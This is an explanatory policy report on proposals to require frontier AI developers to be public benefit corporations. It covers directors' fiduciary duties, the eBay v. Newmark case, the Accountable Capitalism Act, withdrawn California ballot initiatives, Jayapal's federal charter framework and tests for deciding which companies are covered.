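# Requiring Frontier AI Developers to Be Public Benefit Corporations

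## What a public benefit corporation is, and why some would require it of AI developers

A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company whose charter names a benefit to the public, and whose directors must balance that benefit against shareholders' returns. It can raise money from investors, pay dividends and list its shares like any other company. Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, both chose this form. Some proposals would require every frontier developer, meaning a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, to be a PBC or have a similar duty.

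The form has little track record among large companies. Boston 25 News, in *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, names the eyewear company Warby Parker, the insurer Lemonade and the software developer Veeva Systems among the few publicly traded PBCs, all much smaller than Anthropic or OpenAI. Anthropic joined them in November 2026, selling shares at $83 each, according to its closing notice (Anthropic, 2026). The sale raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Shortly before the sale, KSL, in *Who controls powerful AI?*, reported an expected valuation of $1.5 trillion, the highest of any PBC and a size at which the form is still untested.

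### Who runs an ordinary corporation

A corporation is a legal person, separate from the shareholders who put money into it. The shareholders elect a board of directors, which appoints the chief executive and makes or approves the largest decisions. Shareholders also vote on a few fundamental changes, such as mergers, but they do not give orders to the board or executives. If they dislike how the company is run, they can sell their shares or, sometimes, sue.

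A company files its founding document, called a charter, with a state, and that state's law then governs relations among the company, its directors and its shareholders. Many large American companies choose Delaware. A charter can give different classes of shares different voting rights, and founders often use this to keep control after selling most of the company. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before its listing, the company's seven co-founders hold 50.1% of the votes on matters that go to stockholders generally, though a separate trust elects most of the board.

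Directors owe fiduciary duties, the obligations of people who manage other people's property. The duty of care requires them to inform themselves and deliberate before they decide. The duty of loyalty requires them to act in good faith for the company and its shareholders, not for their own gain. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*, explains that directors of a typical corporation owe these duties to shareholders, who enforce them through votes and lawsuits. A customer or neighbour the company has harmed may have other claims against it, but generally cannot sue the directors for breach of these duties.

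Shareholder primacy is the principle that directors must run a company for its shareholders' financial benefit, and may serve other people's interests only to the extent that this ultimately benefits the shareholders. The standard Delaware example is *eBay Domestic Holdings, Inc. v. Newmark*, in which Chandler (2010), the head of the state's Court of Chancery, decided a dispute over a classified advertising website.

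Craig Newmark and James Buckmaster held most of craigslist's shares and ran the website largely as a community service. Nearly all advertisements were free, the company did no marketing, and about thirty-four people worked there. In 2004 eBay bought a third shareholder's 28.4% stake, under an agreement that expressly let eBay compete with craigslist, and in June 2007 it launched a rival site in the United States. Newmark and Buckmaster asked eBay to sell its stake, and eBay refused. On 1 January 2008 the two men, acting as directors, adopted a rights plan (a "poison pill") that stopped eBay from buying more shares and made it hard for eBay to sell its existing shares as a single block. They also staggered board elections so that eBay could no longer elect a director on its own. Finally, they offered new shares to any shareholder who gave craigslist a right of first refusal on their shares.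 Newmark and Buckmaster accepted the offer and eBay did not, so eBay's stake fell to 24.9%.

Newmark and Buckmaster defended the poison pill as a way to protect craigslist's public-service culture after their deaths, when their heirs might sell to eBay. Chandler rescinded it. He held that directors may promote other people's interests only if doing so eventually produces value for stockholders, and that a policy of openly declining to maximise a for-profit corporation's value cannot justify a poison pill. Because the two men had chosen the corporate form and accepted millions of dollars from eBay, he reasoned, they had to promote the company's value for its stockholders.

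People who cite the case in favor of a mandate sometimes overstate its support for one. Chandler also found as fact that craigslist had no distinctive culture to protect and that the directors wanted to punish eBay, so the plan would probably have failed on a narrower ground. He remarked that if Newmark and Buckmaster had been the only stockholders affected, there would have been no one to object. He also struck down the share offer, but he let the staggered board stand because he judged it by a much more lenient test.

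That gentler test is the business judgment rule. The court presumes that the directors informed themselves, acted in good faith and honestly believed that their decision served the company. It lets the decision stand if it has any rational business purpose. A shareholder can rebut the presumption by showing, for instance, that most of the directors who approved the decision had a personal interest in it, lacked the relevant information or acted in bad faith. The directors must then prove that what they did was entirely fair. The court applied a stricter standard to the poison pill from the outset because it was a takeover defence. Newmark and Buckmaster had to show that it served a proper corporate purpose and was a reasonable response.

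Most decisions about releasing an AI model would fall under the business judgment rule. Chandler's examples of decisions a court will not second-guess include charitable gifts, higher wages and the promotion of a corporate culture, so long as the directors could rationally think that shareholders would eventually gain. A board that holds a model back for three more months of testing will nearly always have such a reason, because a dangerous release could bring lawsuits, new regulation and lost customers. Shareholder primacy becomes a legal problem for a board that admits the delay will cost shareholders money they will never recover, but few boards with competent lawyers would record such an admission.

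A sale of the company is different. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at the University of California, Berkeley, gave Boston 25 News the example of Elon Musk's bid for Twitter. Musk's offer was so far above the valuation by the directors' advisers that, according to Gadinis, the directors would have breached their duties by refusing it, even if they had thought him the wrong person to police public debate. The directors of a PBC could have considered more than the price.

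### Three kinds of benefit company

The phrase "benefit corporation" covers two legal forms, and people often confuse both with a private certificate. A drafter has to distinguish all three because they bind a company in different ways.

Maryland passed the first benefit corporation statute in 2010, and most of the states that followed based theirs on a model statute. Under the model, a company commits itself to the general good of society and the environment, its directors must consider a list of affected groups, and it publishes a yearly report measuring its performance against an outside body's standard. Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, adopted a version of this form in Nevada in 2023 and gave it up the next year. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, quotes xAI's stated purpose as a "material positive impact on society and the environment, taken as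 a whole". This wording is close to the model statute's and includes no commitment specific to AI.

Delaware's public benefit corporation (PBC), created in 2013, departs from the model legislation. A Delaware PBC must name at least one specific public benefit in its charter. It must report to its shareholders at least every two years, but it need not use an outside standard unless its charter or bylaws require one. The founders can therefore write the mission as narrowly or as loosely as they like. Anthropic's is "the responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for the long-term benefit of ...".

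A "B Corp" is a company of any legal form certified by B Lab, a private nonprofit that sets the standards, charges a fee and can withdraw the certificate. B Lab asks companies to write a duty to stakeholders into their governing documents, but the certificate itself creates no duty that a court would enforce. A statute that required frontier developers to be "B Corps" would let B Lab set the requirements, which the statute's sponsors probably would not intend.

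In both legal forms, the company's charter states its public purpose, which makes the purpose more binding than a slogan. Google put "Don't Be Evil" in its prospectus when it went public in 2004, as Boston 25 News recalls, but the phrase bound nobody. How much more a charter purpose binds a company is debatable. California's Legislative Analyst's Office, in *A.G. File No. 2025-033* (2026), describes PBCs as companies "allowed" to pursue a public benefit alongside shareholder value, while Anthropic told investors that the law requires it to balance the two. Both descriptions are fair, because directors must weigh both interests but the law does not specify how much weight each gets. *The Law of the Corporation as AI Law* (2026), a set of conference slides, similarly says that corporate form "confers discretion without directing its exercise".

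### What the leading developers are now

Of the companies in the table below, only Anthropic and OpenAI are PBCs, although the slides describe the leading laboratories as converging on that form. xAI's position has changed more than once. SiliconANGLE's *Elon Musk confirms SpaceX has acquired xAI* (2026) reported the purchase on 2 February and noted that Nevada's records list SpaceX as xAI's managing member. SpaceX is a Texas corporation, according to its *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). OpenAI was still unlisted in November, when its president, Greg Brockman, said it could be ready for an offering in 2027, according to UA.News' *OpenAI may be ready for IPO in 2027, Brockman says*. The information here on Meta and the two Chinese laboratories, DeepSeek and Z.ai, comes from the Future of Life Institute's entries, which date from around the end of 2025.

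| Developer | Legal form, December 2026 | Source |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | Delaware PBC, listed on Nasdaq since November 2026 | Anthropic; CBS News |
| OpenAI | Delaware PBC (OpenAI Group PBC) under a nonprofit foundation's control; unlisted | Future of Life Institute; *The Law of the Corporation as AI Law*; UA.News |
| Google, including Google DeepMind | Ordinary for-profit company; its parent, Alphabet, is publicly traded | Future of Life Institute; *The Law of the Corporation as AI Law* |
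| Meta | Ordinary for-profit company, publicly traded | Future of Life Institute |
| Microsoft | Ordinary for-profit company, publicly traded | *The Law of the Corporation as AI Law* |
| xAI | Part of SpaceX, an ordinary Texas corporation that went public in June 2026 | SpaceX; SiliconANGLE; CBS News |
| DeepSeek | For-profit company | Future of Life Institute |
| Z.ai | For-profit company | Future of Life Institute |

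A law requiring the PBC form would change little for Anthropic and OpenAI, which are already PBCs. It would mainly affect Google, Meta, Microsoft and SpaceX, which have other businesses besides AI and where millions of people bought shares in an ordinary company. Investors tend to dislike the form because it moves power from shareholders to the board. A state legislature also cannot change the charter of a company in China.

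### The argument from externalities

The simplest case for a mandate starts from the economic concept of an externality, a harm or benefit that falls on people who had no part in the decision. A factory that pays nothing to the people downstream will pollute a river more than it would if it had to compensate them. An AI developer may be in the same position when it releases a model that helps somebody attack a hospital's computers, because the hospital and its patients bear most of the loss.

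In a hypothetical case, a developer can release a model now or after another three months of testing. Releasing now is worth $200 million more to shareholders. The extra testing would remove a 1% chance of an accident that does $50 billion of damage, so the expected harm from skipping it is $500 million. If the developer would end up paying a tenth of any damage, through lawsuits and lost business, its expected cost is $50 million. Releasing early would then leave its shareholders $150 million better off but society as a whole $300 million worse off.

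In symbols, let *B* be the shareholders' gain from early release, *p* the probability of the accident, *H* the harm it would do, and *s* the share of that harm that the company pays. A board that serves shareholders alone releases early whenever *B* > *spH*, while a board that counted the whole harm would do so only if *B* > *pH*. The smaller *s* is, the more often the two boards would decide differently. *s* shrinks in the cases that people worry about most, because shareholders can lose no more than they invested and a bankrupt company cannot pay its victims in full. A developer worth $100 billion could pay at most a tenth of a trillion-dollar loss.

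The usual remedies for an externality are liability, taxes and regulation, which raise *s* or forbid the act. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* recounts two reasons the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales give for changing directors' duties as well. The first is that governments cannot write rules that make companies bear all of their external costs. The second is that avoiding a harm is often cheaper than cleaning it up, as when a company leaves coal unburned instead of burning it and then scrubbing the air. This second reason seems to apply well to AI models whose files anyone can download, since the developer cannot recall the copies.

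Hart and Zingales also explain how a well-meaning company stops acting on its good intentions, a process they call amoral drift. Each small shareholder knows that one vote will not decide a takeover, so even shareholders who care about the damage will sell to a bidder who promises higher profits by dirtier means. Boards expect this and adopt the dirtier strategy first. Boards also tend to believe that the law obliges them to maximise shareholder value, which encourages the same strategy even when there is no bidder.

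The case for the PBC is strongest at that last step. Scholars cited in the chapter call the form nearly redundant, since the business judgment rule already protects most directors who spend money on the public's behalf. But if directors overestimate what they owe to shareholders, a plain correction in the charter could change what they do, even if it changed very little about what a court would make them do. Whether it would is an empirical question that the example of the two boards cannot settle.

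The arithmetic also excludes what patients, students and businesses may gain from having a better model three months sooner, and most of that gain never reaches the shareholders either. A duty to the public can therefore justify speed as well as caution. AI executives already make the case for speed when they promise cures for cancer, and a board with a broad enough mission could cite that mission to support either decision.

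### A form, a duty or a charter with conditions

"Make them public benefit corporations" can stand for three different laws.

A form mandate requires a company to become a PBC, or adopt a similar form, before it develops frontier models. The form now binds only companies that choose it, which presumably leaves out those whose owners least want it. A mandate would cover those companies too, but it would also carry over any weaknesses in the existing form.

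A legislature could impose a public-interest duty by statute without changing the company's corporate form. For example, it could require the directors of any frontier developer to take reasonable care to avoid catastrophic harm to the public. Alphabet could stay an ordinary corporation, and its directors would still owe the duty. The statute's drafters would have to supply everything that corporate law would otherwise have provided, including who may sue and what they can win.

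A charter with conditions is closer to a licence. The government grants the right to operate and attaches terms to it, as the United States does with national banks. A proposed California ballot measure, which the Legislative Analyst's Office reviewed in January 2026, would have attached such terms only to large AI companies that already had public benefit or nonprofit status. A seven-member commission would have approved each company's plan for meeting its public commitments, audited it and issued binding directives, with civil penalties starting at 5% of annual gross revenue. The measure would not have covered an ordinary corporation building the same models.

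The three laws act on a board in different ways. A form mandate changes what the directors must weigh, a statutory duty can add the prospect of losing a lawsuit, and a conditional charter can give an outsider a veto. Each should be judged by whether it would change a release decision or a safety budget. For example, a board might have a finished model, an unresolved warning from its own testers and a competitor about to launch. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told Boston 25 News that the real test comes when the public benefit "becomes costly", as it would for this board. Its decision should be compared with what the same directors would do under an ordinary charter, facing the same competitor, because some of them would have waited anyway.

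## The proposals so far and what each would require

None of the American proposals below would specifically require frontier developers to become PBCs. The closest is a Senate bill that would impose a duty similar to a PBC's on every very large company. One California initiative would have regulated only AI developers that were already PBCs. The remaining proposals mostly leave the corporate form unchanged and either regulate what the company does or change who sits on its board.

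### The Accountable Capitalism Act

Elizabeth Warren, a Democratic senator from Massachusetts, first introduced this bill in 2018. It was not written with AI in mind, but her office's summary says its approach derives from the benefit corporation model, so it is a good example of how a legislature might make that model compulsory.

The December 2024 version of the U.S. Senate's *Accountable Capitalism Act* (2024) would create an Office of United States Corporations in the Commerce Department. Any corporation or limited liability company that did business across state lines and took in more than $1 billion in a tax year would need a charter from this office. The bill counts companies under common control as one, so a group could not avoid the requirement by splitting itself up.

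Revenue is a poor guide to who builds frontier models. The Act would cover Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft, along with every supermarket chain and airline with enough revenue. It would miss a new laboratory that trained a frontier model with investors' money before selling anything, as well as companies organised abroad.

A company that failed to get its charter would no longer be a corporation under federal law. The bill does not specify the practical effects. Shareholders would presumably keep their limited liability, which comes from state law, but the company's tax treatment might change substantially.

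Each chartered company would have to pursue a "general public benefit", which the bill defines as a material positive impact on society from the business taken as a whole. This definition is close to the model statute's wording and to xAI's old statement of purpose, and much looser than the specific benefit Delaware requires. Directors would have to seek this benefit and balance shareholders' financial interests against the best interests of people the company materially affects. They would have to consider employees (including suppliers' employees), customers, communities, the local and global environment, and the company's own short-term and long-term interests, but would not have to put any of these first.

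The new duty might make Anthropic's mission less clear, because it would add a general benefit to the company's existing commitment to develop AI responsibly. The board could still put safety first, but it would have more interests to cite if it chose not to.

The bill also gives directors strong protection. A director would meet the bill's duty by making a decision that passes its version of the business judgment rule. Directors and officers would not pay damages for the company's failure to create a public benefit unless its charter provided otherwise, and the company would not pay them either. Directors would owe no duty to the people meant to benefit.

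Only the company, or shareholders suing on its behalf, could go to court to enforce the duty. Together, those shareholders would need to own at least 2% of a class of the company's shares, or 5% of its parent company. At the $1.5 trillion valuation expected for Anthropic before its listing, 2% of the company would be worth about $30 billion. A board with a finished model, an unresolved warning and a competitor about to launch could therefore discuss the warning, release the model anyway and have little to fear from a lawsuit.

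The worker-elected directors might matter more to that board. Employees would elect at least two-fifths of the directors, under rules that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) would write. The testers who raised the warning would have colleagues on the board, although employees who own stock may also want a fast launch. On a ten-seat board at Anthropic, employees would elect at least four directors, and the trust that now elects most of the board would have to elect all six of the others to keep its majority.

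The bill defines "covered employee" so loosely that it includes contractors, interns and job applicants, so on a literal reading people who had only applied to OpenAI could vote for its directors. The SEC would have to address this in its rules.

A company that went 180 days without enough worker-elected directors would owe between $50,000 and $100,000 for each day. That is at most $36.5 million a year, which a company of this size could easily pay. The Office could also revoke the company's charter, which is a more serious threat.

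The Office could also revoke a charter if the company knowingly or repeatedly broke the bill's limits on political spending, or if a state attorney general petitioned for revocation. To decide on a petition, the Office's director would consider whether the company had engaged in "repeated, egregious, and illegal misconduct" that caused significant harm, and whether it had failed to deal with the causes. The bill does not list neglect of the public benefit as a ground for revocation. A reckless release that broke no other law probably would not qualify.

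Revocation would also be slow. The company would have 180 days to respond to a petition, the director would have up to another 180 days to rule, and the revocation would take effect a year after that. A frontier developer could release several generations of models in that time. The Commerce Secretary would also have to approve the revocation, and the President could remove the director at any time.

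A clause separate from the public-benefit duty could affect release dates. It would bar directors and officers from selling shares for five years after acquiring them, or for three years after the company bought back its own stock on the market. They would therefore gain less from a jump in the share price on launch day. But the clause exempts shares they owned before the Act passed, which would include the founders' present holdings.

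The Senate referred the 2024 bill to its commerce committee, and it lapsed when that Congress ended about three weeks later. An earlier version, summarised in Legilist's *Accountable Capitalism Act*, contained the same balancing duty.

### The California initiatives

On 1 December 2025 Alexander Oldham submitted two ballot initiatives to California's attorney general. Only the first used a developer's corporate form to determine whether the rules applied to it.

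The first, No. 25-0033, is the public-benefit commission measure discussed earlier. The two official descriptions differ on its scope. The Legislative Analyst's Office lists the tests as spending on computing, a connection with California, and public benefit or nonprofit status. The California Attorney General's *Regulates Certain Public Benefit Corporations and Nonprofits Engaged in Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the petition's official title and summary, refers to companies incorporated as PBCs or nonprofits "under California law". Anthropic and OpenAI Group are Delaware PBCs, so if the attorney general's wording is exact, the measure would have covered neither of the companies it was presumably written for.

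The plans a company filed would have had to address its public commitments, human oversight of its systems, and the concentration of power. The commission would have compared companies' plans and run a yearly public competition for better ideas. According to the attorney general's summary, companies would also have had to assist workers displaced by AI and get the commission's approval before substantially expanding their systems' capabilities. The approval requirement would have gone much further than a duty to weigh interests, because a company's board could not have made that decision on its own.

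Fines could have risen from an initial 5% of the company's revenue to as much as 100% if it did not fix a violation. Executives who knowingly broke the rules could have faced penalties of up to $10 million per violation. Certain wilful misconduct, such as expanding a system's capabilities without authorisation, would have been a felony punishable by up to five years in prison. A broad group of individuals could also have sued, whereas under Warren's bill a shareholder with 1% of the company could not sue alone.

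Covered companies would also have paid the commission 1% to 2% of their California revenue every year. A PBC with $5 billion of revenue in the state would have owed $50 million to $100 million, while an ordinary corporation selling similar models would have owed nothing, so developers would have had a reason to avoid the PBC form. The Legislative Analyst's Office estimated the commission's costs at tens of millions of dollars a year, which one such company might have covered alone. The office thought developers might change their research or investment in California in response, but it was uncertain how the measure would affect tax revenue and how much of it would survive in court.

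According to Ballotpedia's *California Establish Public Benefit AI Accountability Commission Initiative (2026)*, the state cleared the measure for signature-gathering on 4 February 2026, and it was withdrawn on 26 February. Ballotpedia gives no reason. Oldham's other initiative was also withdrawn that month. One guess is that the timetable was too tight, since a measure needed 546,651 valid signatures and the state suggested submitting them by 17 April, about ten weeks after clearance.

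The second initiative, No. 25-0034, is a better template for a requirement meant to cover Google and Meta as well. As amended, Oldham's *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act* (2026) defined a frontier developer as a company that did substantial AI research in California, met at least two of six size tests, and controlled a sufficiently capable system. The size tests included a valuation above $10 billion, AI research spending above $500 million a year, and a training run of more than 10²⁶ floating-point operations, a measure of total computing.

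A new commission would have defined "sufficiently capable". Until then, a system could have qualified by its training compute, by passing professional licensing exams in three fields such as law and medicine, or by working on complex tasks for more than 48 hours without human help. The rules would have exempted a system if its developer had published the model under an open licence, but the developer would have had to assess the risks before publishing.

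This proposal was less strict than a licence, since companies would have had to register with the commission but could have continued their existing work. Each would have written a plan to prevent, reduce or pay for five kinds of harm, including job losses, safety risks and loss of human control. The commission would then have certified companies whose plans met the best practices of other developers of comparable size.

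A certified company could expand its systems' capabilities after giving 14 days' notice. An uncertified one had to give 45 days' notice, and the commission could then delay the expansion for up to 180 days. To do so, the commission had to find that the company's plan was materially inadequate, that this inadequacy created a material risk, that a certified competitor had shown better precautions were feasible, and that a delay was needed to stop the company getting ahead of more careful rivals. If the commission missed its deadlines, the company could go ahead.

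The scheme was a clever response to a board's fear of competitors. Normally, a developer that spends three more months on testing risks losing customers to one that does not. Under the scheme, the careful developer's practices could become the standard for its rivals, and the commission could delay those that fell short. But this relied on at least one developer being careful. Except in an emergency order, the commission could not delay the whole industry, or any developer for lacking a precaution that no company had adopted. Emergency orders required substantial evidence of a grave danger, such as an imminent loss of human control, and expired after 14 days unless the commission held a hearing.

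A company that defied a delay or emergency order risked a penalty of up to 20% of its California revenue for the period of the violation. The maximum for a material breach of its plan was 15%.

A third California initiative would have allowed the reversal of nonprofits' conversions into for-profit companies. This would have interested OpenAI, which began as a nonprofit in 2015. This power could stop a developer from giving up an existing public purpose but could not make an ordinary company adopt one.

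### A federal charter for AI companies

Pramila Jayapal, a Democratic representative from Seattle, announced the National AI Charter Act on 1 October 2026. It was a policy framework, although she and Common Dreams, in its report that day, called it a bill. It was still a framework on 28 November, after the midterm elections, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026). The framework does not define "AI company", so it is not yet clear exactly which businesses it would cover.

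Under the framework described in *Jayapal Introduces Legislative Framework Establishing National Charter System to Rein in AI* (Office of Rep. Pramila Jayapal, 2026), every AI company would need a federal charter to do business in the United States. The office compares the charters to those of national banks, and the testing of models to that of nuclear materials and dangerous weapons. Companies worth $1 billion or more, which include every leading American developer, would need approval from Congress, and a new National AI Charter Authority would approve smaller ones. Charters would need reapproval every ten years, so the leading developers would have to return to Congress.

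Many of the conditions have little to do with catastrophic risk. A company could own AI infrastructure or AI systems, but not both, and it could not take part in search or social media. Google would apparently have to separate its models from its search engine, although the framework does not explain how the restrictions would apply to particular companies. The conditions would also limit surveillance data and require companies to recognise unions. Jayapal's article *AI Companies Should Need a Federal Charter to Operate* (The Capitol Forum, 2026) opens with a 19-year-old who died after turning to ChatGPT for advice about drugs. Harms like that do not require a frontier model, which may be why she wants to charter the whole industry.

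The framework would require developers to demonstrate the safety of high-risk systems in isolated government facilities and get federal approval before release, so the board with the unresolved warning would no longer make the final decision. Developers would also have to maintain shutdown controls that federal inspectors could trigger.

It is less clear whether the framework would also change directors' duties to shareholders, since neither Broadband Breakfast's article nor Jayapal's announcement mentions such a change. According to the article, the company would have a legal duty to identify and prevent systemic risks and public harm. Executives would certify safety and compliance every quarter under penalty of perjury. The board would include a technical safety specialist, a union representative and a public-interest advocate, and an independent chief safety officer would report to it.

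If the eventual bill made no such change, a public-interest advocate on Alphabet's board would owe shareholders the same duties as every other director, and so could not openly sacrifice shareholders' returns for the public's sake. The charter would instead work by making some profitable choices illegal, since directors may not knowingly have a company break the law to make money. That could be a strong constraint where the charter's terms are precise, but a general duty to prevent "public harm" would leave much more room for argument.

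The ultimate sanction is loss of the charter, and with it the right to operate. State attorneys general could enforce the federal requirements, and states could adopt stricter ones. Lina Khan, former chair of the Federal Trade Commission, endorsed the framework. Common Dreams noted that President Trump and House Speaker Mike Johnson had publicly opposed legislative restrictions on the industry. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) describes the FRONTIER Act, which was at least introduced as a bill and consists of rules on conduct, such as incident reporting and outside review.

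### Changing the board

Abdul El-Sayed, who ran for the Senate in Michigan, proposed going well beyond Jayapal's three board seats. Abdul for Senate's *First, Do No Harm* (2026) would have the public appoint or elect half of a frontier developer's directors plus one, and shareholders would choose the rest. Public directors could not later work for a major technology company. Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta would have to divest their controlling interests.

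If directors representing the public held a majority on the board, they could vote to hold a model back. But if the developer remained an ordinary corporation, shareholder primacy would apply to them too, and investors could sue them for openly putting the public first. The proposal would need to change the directors' duty as well as who sits on the board. Requiring the PBC form would be one way to change that duty.

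The campaign also supported Senator Bernie Sanders's American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act, which would transfer 50% of the equity in the largest AI companies to the public. That would give the public a large share of the profits and might also give the government a reason to want models released quickly.

Law professors Jennifer Fan of Loyola Law School in Los Angeles and Xuan-Thao Nguyen of the University of Washington propose a much smaller change in *Novel Corporate Governance Structures* (2025). States would amend their corporate law to require an AI Safety Committee on the board of every AI startup. The committee would have three members, all independent directors and experts in AI safety. They would keep up with AI's risks and benefits to the company, recommend a compliance framework to the full board and require periodic audits.

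Fan and Nguyen studied the unusual structures of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, and concluded that boards designed to balance mission and profit have the same conflicts as conventional ones, and possibly worse. In May 2024 Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's "superalignment" safety team, resigned. Fan and Nguyen take this and other departures as a sign that OpenAI's combination of a nonprofit and a for-profit company was ineffective. They want AI startups to return to a conventional structure, in which the board makes safety a priority "for the benefit of the shareholders", so it would be a mistake to cite them in support of a PBC mandate.

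Fan and Nguyen base the committee on the audit, compensation and nominating committees of public companies, but differences in enforcement weaken the comparison. The federal regulation they quote makes a company state whether it has these committees. The requirement to have them comes mostly from the stock exchanges' listing rules, and an exchange can delist a company that breaks them. Fan and Nguyen name no enforcer or penalty for their own rule, and a private startup cannot be delisted. Their focus on startups also leaves out Google, Meta and Microsoft.

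The committee members might also lack independence. Fan and Nguyen acknowledge that everybody in venture capital knows everybody else, and they suggest publishing a list of possible members on the website of the National Venture Capital Association. That is the investors' own trade body, so it seems a poor place to find people who will stand up to investors.

Even a very good committee could only make recommendations, and the full board could hear its warning and release the model anyway. But the directors would find it harder to claim afterwards that nobody had told them, which may be enough to justify a modest change to corporate law.

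### The proposals side by side

Only the Accountable Capitalism Act would clearly change what the directors of an ordinary corporation must consider. The two Oldham initiatives and Jayapal's framework would give a public body more direct power over what a developer may do.

| Proposal | Companies covered | Main duty or requirement | Enforcer and sanction | Status | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
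| Accountable Capitalism Act | US companies with over $1 billion in yearly receipts, in any industry | Directors seek a general public benefit and balance interests; employees elect two-fifths of the board | Company or shareholders with 2% may sue over the duty; federal office may revoke the charter on other grounds | Introduced December 2024; lapsed | U.S. Senate |
| California No. 25-0033 | Large AI developers that are already PBCs or nonprofits | Approved public benefit plan; permission for major capability increases | State commission and private suits; fines from 5% to 100% of revenue, and prison for some wilful misconduct | Withdrawn February 2026 | Legislative Analyst's Office; California Attorney General; Ballotpedia |
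| California No. 25-0034 | Frontier developers with substantial research in California, whatever their form | Registration; plan to prevent or pay for harms; notice before capability increases | State commission; delays of up to 180 days and fines of up to 20% of California revenue | Withdrawn February 2026 | Oldham |
| National AI Charter Act | Every "AI company", a term not yet defined | Company prevents public harm; federal approval of high-risk systems; three reserved board seats | Federal authority and state attorneys general; loss of charter | Framework, not an introduced bill, in November 2026 | Office of Rep. Pramila Jayapal; Broadband Breakfast |
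| El-Sayed's plan | Frontier AI companies | Public appoints or elects half the directors plus one | Public directors could outvote the others | Campaign proposal, 2026 | Abdul for Senate |
| AI Safety Committee | AI startups | Three independent safety experts on a board committee | None named | Academic proposal, 2025 | Fan and Nguyen |

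## Deciding which companies are covered and whether they can leave

A law requiring frontier AI developers to be public benefit corporations needs criteria for which companies count as frontier developers. Rules on model testing can apply to some of a company's models and not others, but its legal form applies to the whole company. The criteria therefore have to identify companies rather than models, and they should cover mostly the same companies from year to year.

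### Computing power, revenue or research spending

SB 1047, a California safety bill that the governor vetoed in September 2024, included a well-known computing test. It applied to models whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations, and an amendment added that the computing had to cost at least $100 million. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that tests like this already miss capable models. OpenAI's o1-mini, a small model that reasons before it answers, beat many frontier models at coding but almost certainly fell below the threshold.

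Companies could also dispute how much computing counts toward the threshold. A developer may use one model to write training material for another, or restart a failed run from an earlier checkpoint. The statute would have to specify whether to count the computing used to write the material or spent on the failed run. Developers near the threshold would favour whichever rule kept them under it.

Missing a small model matters less for a public benefit corporation requirement than it did for SB 1047, because one model above the threshold is enough to cover the whole company. The greater risk is covering too many companies. As computing gets cheaper, a threshold that covers only a handful of developers today could later force a small firm to rewrite its charter.

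Revenue is easier to measure. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published a draft bill for companies that have at least $500 million in annual revenue and have trained a frontier model. According to *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026), this would cover OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. The frontier model requirement excludes the supermarkets and airlines that Warren's bill would cover. But like Warren's bill, the draft would not cover a new laboratory with no sales. Trahan told Hendrix that she and her colleagues were still considering where to set the revenue threshold.

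Ball and Ramakrishnan prefer a test based on spending. Their sample wording covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. They estimate that five to ten American firms develop frontier systems, and expect that list to change much more slowly than the models do.

| Test | Developers it would catch | Developers it could miss |
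| --- | --- | --- |
| More than 10²⁶ operations in training | Any company with one large enough model, including small firms as computing gets cheaper | Companies that build capable models with less training |
| Over $1 billion in revenue | Google, Meta, Microsoft and SpaceX, along with large companies that have nothing to do with AI | A new laboratory with no sales |
| At least $500 million in revenue and a frontier model | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI | A new laboratory with no sales |
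| Over $1 billion a year on AI research | Probably most of the leading American developers, including a well-funded laboratory with no sales | Companies that develop models cheaply |

The spending test suits a mandate on corporate form best, since it can cover a company before it finishes its first frontier model. But a company with a cloud business could lower its counted spending by booking new chips as cloud equipment instead of AI research. Drafters could also cover any company that does a large training run, and keep a company covered for a few years after it drops below either threshold.

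### The subsidiary or the parent

All of these tests depend on which company's money and models are counted. In March 2025 xAI bought the social network X in a $33 billion all-stock deal, according to Fortune (2026), and in February 2026 xAI became part of SpaceX. Bloomberg's *Musk's SpaceX Merger Provides Lifeline for Debt-Ridden xAI* (2026) described xAI's revenue as scant compared with SpaceX's, and much of xAI's revenue came from Musk's other businesses. BetaNews' *SpaceX Merges With xAI in Historic $1.25 Trillion Deal* (2026) put SpaceX's 2025 revenue at an estimated $15 billion to $16 billion. If the test counts the whole group, SpaceX exceeds $500 million. If it counts only the AI unit, whether that unit exceeds $500 million may depend on what Musk's companies charge each other.

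The drafter then has to decide which companies owe the duty. Suppose a law made Alphabet put its AI work into a PBC subsidiary but didn't require Alphabet itself to become a PBC. Under the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* chapter, only shareholders can sue over the balancing duty, and Alphabet would own every share, so only Alphabet could sue. The subsidiary would also owe its public benefit report only to Alphabet, unless its charter or bylaws required it to publish the report.

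Alphabet would also choose the subsidiary's directors. If they held back a model, Alphabet could replace them, cut their computing budget, or move the staff and the model to another unit. The directors would at least have a duty concerned only with AI, and there would be a record of their decisions. That seems a small gain unless somebody other than Alphabet appoints some of the directors or can enforce the duty. OpenAI's PBC also has a controlling owner, but that owner is a nonprofit with the same mission, so its power could support the duty.

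Putting the duty on the parent company would bind the board that controls the money and give outside shareholders a chance to sue. But the parent's directors would have to balance the interests of everyone the whole company affects. At SpaceX that would include satellite customers and users of X, and the board could name rural internet access as its public benefit unless the statute required one related to AI. Alphabet's board may also have little to do with individual model releases, which managers several levels down could decide.

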